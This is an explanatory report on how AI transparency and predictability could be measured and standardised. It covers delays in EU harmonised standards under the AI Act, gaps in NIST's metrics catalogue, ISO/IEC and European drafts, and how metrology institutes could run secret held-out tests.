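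These safeguards let outsiders object but don't ensure that anyone acts on their objections. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness in November 2026. People could also have trouble getting access to the finished standards, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards.

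Separating the method from the threshold would help. A committee could specify how to calculate an error rate for each group of applicants, and elected politicians could decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable. The committee would still have to make some value judgements, such as what counts as an error, but the most openly political choice would belong to people whom voters can remove.

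### Standards that arrive after the law

The record in Europe supports the complaint that standards take too long.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission first requests the standards |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| June 2025 | The Commission issues a new request, with a deadline of 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026 |
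| July 2026 | The EU postpones the rules for high-risk systems |
| October 2026 | The Commission publishes the reference of the first harmonised standard |
| December 2027 | Rules begin to apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| August 2028 | Rules begin to apply to AI safety components in regulated products |

The first standard took more than three years from the original request. The JRC brief attributes the delay to the difficulty of agreeing on new projects and their scope, which often strained the committees' decision-making processes.

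The rules for uses such as recruitment were due to apply in August 2026. According to Mondaq, the EU postponed them so that the necessary standards and other support could be put in place. Developers will not have to comply before they know how assessors will judge them, but because the committees are late, job applicants will go without the Act's protection for 16 more months.

The emergency measures to speed up the work also have drawbacks. A small group of experts who were already active in the work finishes six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive result, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and address any comments in the next version. A civil society group could therefore point out a real flaw during the enquiry, and the flaw could still be in the first version developers use. CEN and CENELEC describe the measures as exceptional and temporary,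 and promise to begin preparing the next versions immediately after publication.

The EU could avoid both rushing standards and waiting for complete ones by publishing rules for reporting tests first and adding specific metrics later, which would fit Fiscus's advice to start with small problems. Developers would then have to disclose their samples and error bars even while experts still disagree about thresholds.

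### What is in NIST's catalogue

NIST's AI Metrology Center is an online catalogue of metrics and measurement methods. Users can filter it by the characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's risk management framework, such as "Safe" or "Accountable & Transparent". On 25 November 2026 it had 146 entries, each with a short definition, references and sometimes links to software. NIST stresses that inclusion isn't an endorsement and doesn't mean a method is suitable.

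No entry is named predictability, and neither the Brier score nor pass^k is listed. The closest entry to calibration is "Test Fairness (Well-Calibration)", which requires that applicants with the same score have the same chance of a good outcome in each group. If a model gave applicants in two groups a 90% chance of success, and only 60% of those applicants in each group succeeded, it would pass even though its forecasts were badly wrong.

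Nineteen entries have the "Accountable & Transparent" label. None of them scores what a developer discloses.

| Type of entry | Number | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 8 | Percent agreement, Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa, Scott's pi, Gwet's AC1, Krippendorff's alpha, Kendall's W, intraclass correlation |
| General research methods | 7 | Field pilots, focus groups and interviews, impact assessment, post-deployment feedback, experiments with people, usability research, user surveys |
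| Benchmarks for language models | 2 | ETHICS, TruthfulQA |
| Other measures | 2 | Normalized trust, sanity check success |

The seven general methods are labeled with every characteristic, so they are not specific to transparency. The two benchmarks test a model's answers about ethics and its tendency to repeat common falsehoods. "Normalized trust" measures how confident users feel, which can be high even when they have been told nothing. "Sanity check success" measures whether an explanation highlights relevant features, such as the animal in a photograph rather than the background.

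The measures of agreement are useful to anyone who scores documents, even though they don't produce a score for transparency. Gwet's AC1, for example, is less affected than kappa when scorers award nearly all the points. For two scorers who each award 95% of the points and agree on 90 of 100 items, kappa is slightly below zero. With two possible grades, AC1 calculates chance agreement as 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which gives:

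AC1 = (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.89

The two statistics use different ideas of chance agreement, so a report that gives only one of them can be misleading.

The catalogue includes ways of studying how well people can predict a model, but lists them under "Explainable & Interpretable", so a user who selected only the transparency label wouldn't find them. "Human response time" is how long a person takes to simulate or predict a system, and "subjective difficulty" is how hard the person found it. Two other entries adjust or analyse these difficulty ratings.

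Another entry, the "information transfer rate", divides the mutual information between a person's predictions and the model's outputs by the time taken. Mutual information measures how much you learn about one from knowing the other. Suppose a model answers yes half the time and no half the time. A clerk who predicts 90% of the answers correctly, with errors equally common in both directions, conveys 0.53 bits per prediction. If each prediction takes ten seconds, the rate is 0.053 bits per second. A colleague who is right 80% of the time but takes four seconds per prediction has a higher rate, 0.070 bits per second.

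The faster clerk scores higher despite making twice as many errors. This measure may be reasonable for comparing two explanations of the same model, but it is wrong for an office that needs correct forecasts. A clerk who was *wrong* 90% of the time would also get 0.053, because reversing every prediction would make 90% of them right.

"Change in performance accuracy of human output" is more useful here. It compares people's accuracy at a task with and without a system's explanations. If the task is predicting the system's output, this is the gain that Hase and Bansal measured in the paper the entry cites. But the definition doesn't specify the task, so two teams could use the same entry to measure different things.

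Only three definitions contain a numerical cut-off, and none of these is for transparency or for predicting a system. One is the 0.8 ratio for demographic parity, another separates small, medium and large differences between groups, and the third is the usual 0.05 level for statistical significance.

The catalogue is broad enough to include CrowS-Pairs, one of the stereotyping benchmarks that Wallach and colleagues criticise for leaving crowdworkers to decide what a stereotype is. A developer could cite the catalogue to make such a test look official, despite the disclaimer. A short note on each entry's known weaknesses would make this harder.

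Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Anyone with a free account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, can propose a metric, and NIST estimates that its guided form takes about half an hour. Reviewers discuss each proposal in public. The Brier score has a formula and has been used for more than 70 years, so someone could write its entry in an afternoon. A metric for disclosures would take longer, because its author would first have to say which information matters and to whom.

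### International standards and European drafts

ISO and IEC define both predictability and transparency in their terminology standard, but it doesn't include tests. They give more practical guidance in technical specifications (TS), which they can publish while a subject is still developing. TS 25058 covers evaluating the quality of AI systems, TS 42119-2 covers testing, and TS 6254 covers approaches to explainability. A draft numbered 42007 covers the design of conformity assessment schemes. For transparency, IEEE 7001 has levels that a buyer can choose from, and ISO/IEC 12792 has categories of information.

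Once the European Commission has published a harmonised standard's reference, EU law presumes that a high-risk system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that this gives developers legal certainty. According to the JRC brief, a document that contains only guidance and recommendations can't create this presumption, because an assessor needs requirements that a system can meet or fail to meet.

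The first standard to qualify was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The Commission announced the publication of the standard's reference on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires developers to have a quality management system.

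That presumption doesn't extend to Article 13 on transparency or Article 15 on accuracy. The vendor of the ranking model could have well-run procedures for testing, record-keeping and complaints and still sell a model that ranks applicants badly. Good management makes this less likely, but checking the procedures doesn't measure how well the model performs.

Standards closer to the subject are still drafts. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for enquiry in May 2026. A separate series, the "AI trustworthiness framework", covers transparency and accuracy, among other subjects, but public catalogues don't make clear which part covers what. The German standards body DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract is about transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as Part 4, with terminology, concepts,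 requirements and guidance that aren't specific to any sector.

| Document | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Published | Definitions of both properties |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | Published | General procedure for evaluating quality |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published | General procedure for testing |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published | Guidance on methods for explainability |
| ISO/IEC 42007 | Draft | Guidance on designing assessment schemes |
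| EN 18286 | Published | Requirements for a company's quality management |
| prEN 18228 | Draft | Method for managing risk |
| prEN 18229 series | Draft | Terms, requirements and guidance on transparency, accuracy and related subjects |

None of the published documents in the table sets a minimum level of predictability or transparency for models. A shortage of standards doesn't explain this. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the European AI committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. One of the published documents covers the competence of professional AI ethicists.

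For transparency, the JRC brief suggests building on the ISO/IEC taxonomy, provided that it covers risks to individuals and society. European standards would then add requirements for the documents themselves. The information should be "comprehensive, meaningful, accessible and understandable" for its intended audience. An assessor could use a list to check whether a document is comprehensive, but would need to test readers to find out whether they understand it. A standard that required only the list would leave out whether readers understand the document, which matters most to the finance office's clerk.

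The European standards will also not address much of the public debate about transparency, because the standardisation request covers high-risk systems and excludes the Act's separate obligations for general-purpose AI models. If the vendor built its ranking model on a chatbot company's model, the standards would apply to the finished ranking system but not to what the chatbot company must publish about its own model.

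### What metrology institutes can contribute

Metrology institutes have experience of testing products without letting the makers see the test, as in NIST's face recognition evaluations. At the 2021 workshop, Jonathon Phillips described an early programme called FERET, whose organisers divided their photographs into two sets. Researchers used one to develop their software, and the organisers kept the other for supervised tests. NIST's face recognition tests still use data that developers can't see.

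The same arrangement could work for the invoice model. An institute could collect 4,000 invoices, check the amounts and keep the invoices secret. Vendors would hand over their software for testing, and every buyer could compare the results. If a vendor insisted on running the model on its own servers, it would see the invoices during the test, so the institute would have to replace them afterwards or forbid the vendor to keep them.

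Face recognition suits this kind of test because whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact. The amount on an invoice is also a matter of fact. An institute could also use its secret invoices to measure predictability, by asking clerks or an assessor to forecast the model's errors before it runs. The institute couldn't test transparency this way, because no set of secret answers shows how much a vendor should have disclosed.

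The National Physical Laboratory's position paper proposes that measurement institutes extend their expertise in traceable measurement to AI, but it doesn't provide a test with a pass mark. Legal metrology sets pass marks for scales in the form of a largest permitted error, but no law yet specifies one for language models. Recital 74 cites legal metrology as an example of how measurement can support trade, but says only that the Commission should encourage methods for AI.

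Institutes could also check the tools that assessors use. Chuck Howell of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, told the 2021 workshop that avionics engineers have to show that their testing tools are fit for the job. He said that tools for investigating why an AI model produced an output often do not meet that standard. The same concern applies to language models that grade other models' answers. CAISI now lists automated scoring and the statistical validity of benchmarks among the subjects it studies. It has also worked on error bars in the guidance published as NIST AI 800-3.

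Governments have begun to agree on some test methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from nine countries and the EU. In February 2026 it published key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). This work is a step towards a common procedure. A developer that sells in several countries would benefit if regulators in each accepted the same test report.

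The agreement is still preliminary, and it covers how to run tests, not what result is good enough. Its members have different laws and different views about acceptable risk, so they may never agree on a single pass mark. They don't need one to agree on a test method, because countries that set different limits for an error rate can still measure it in the same way.
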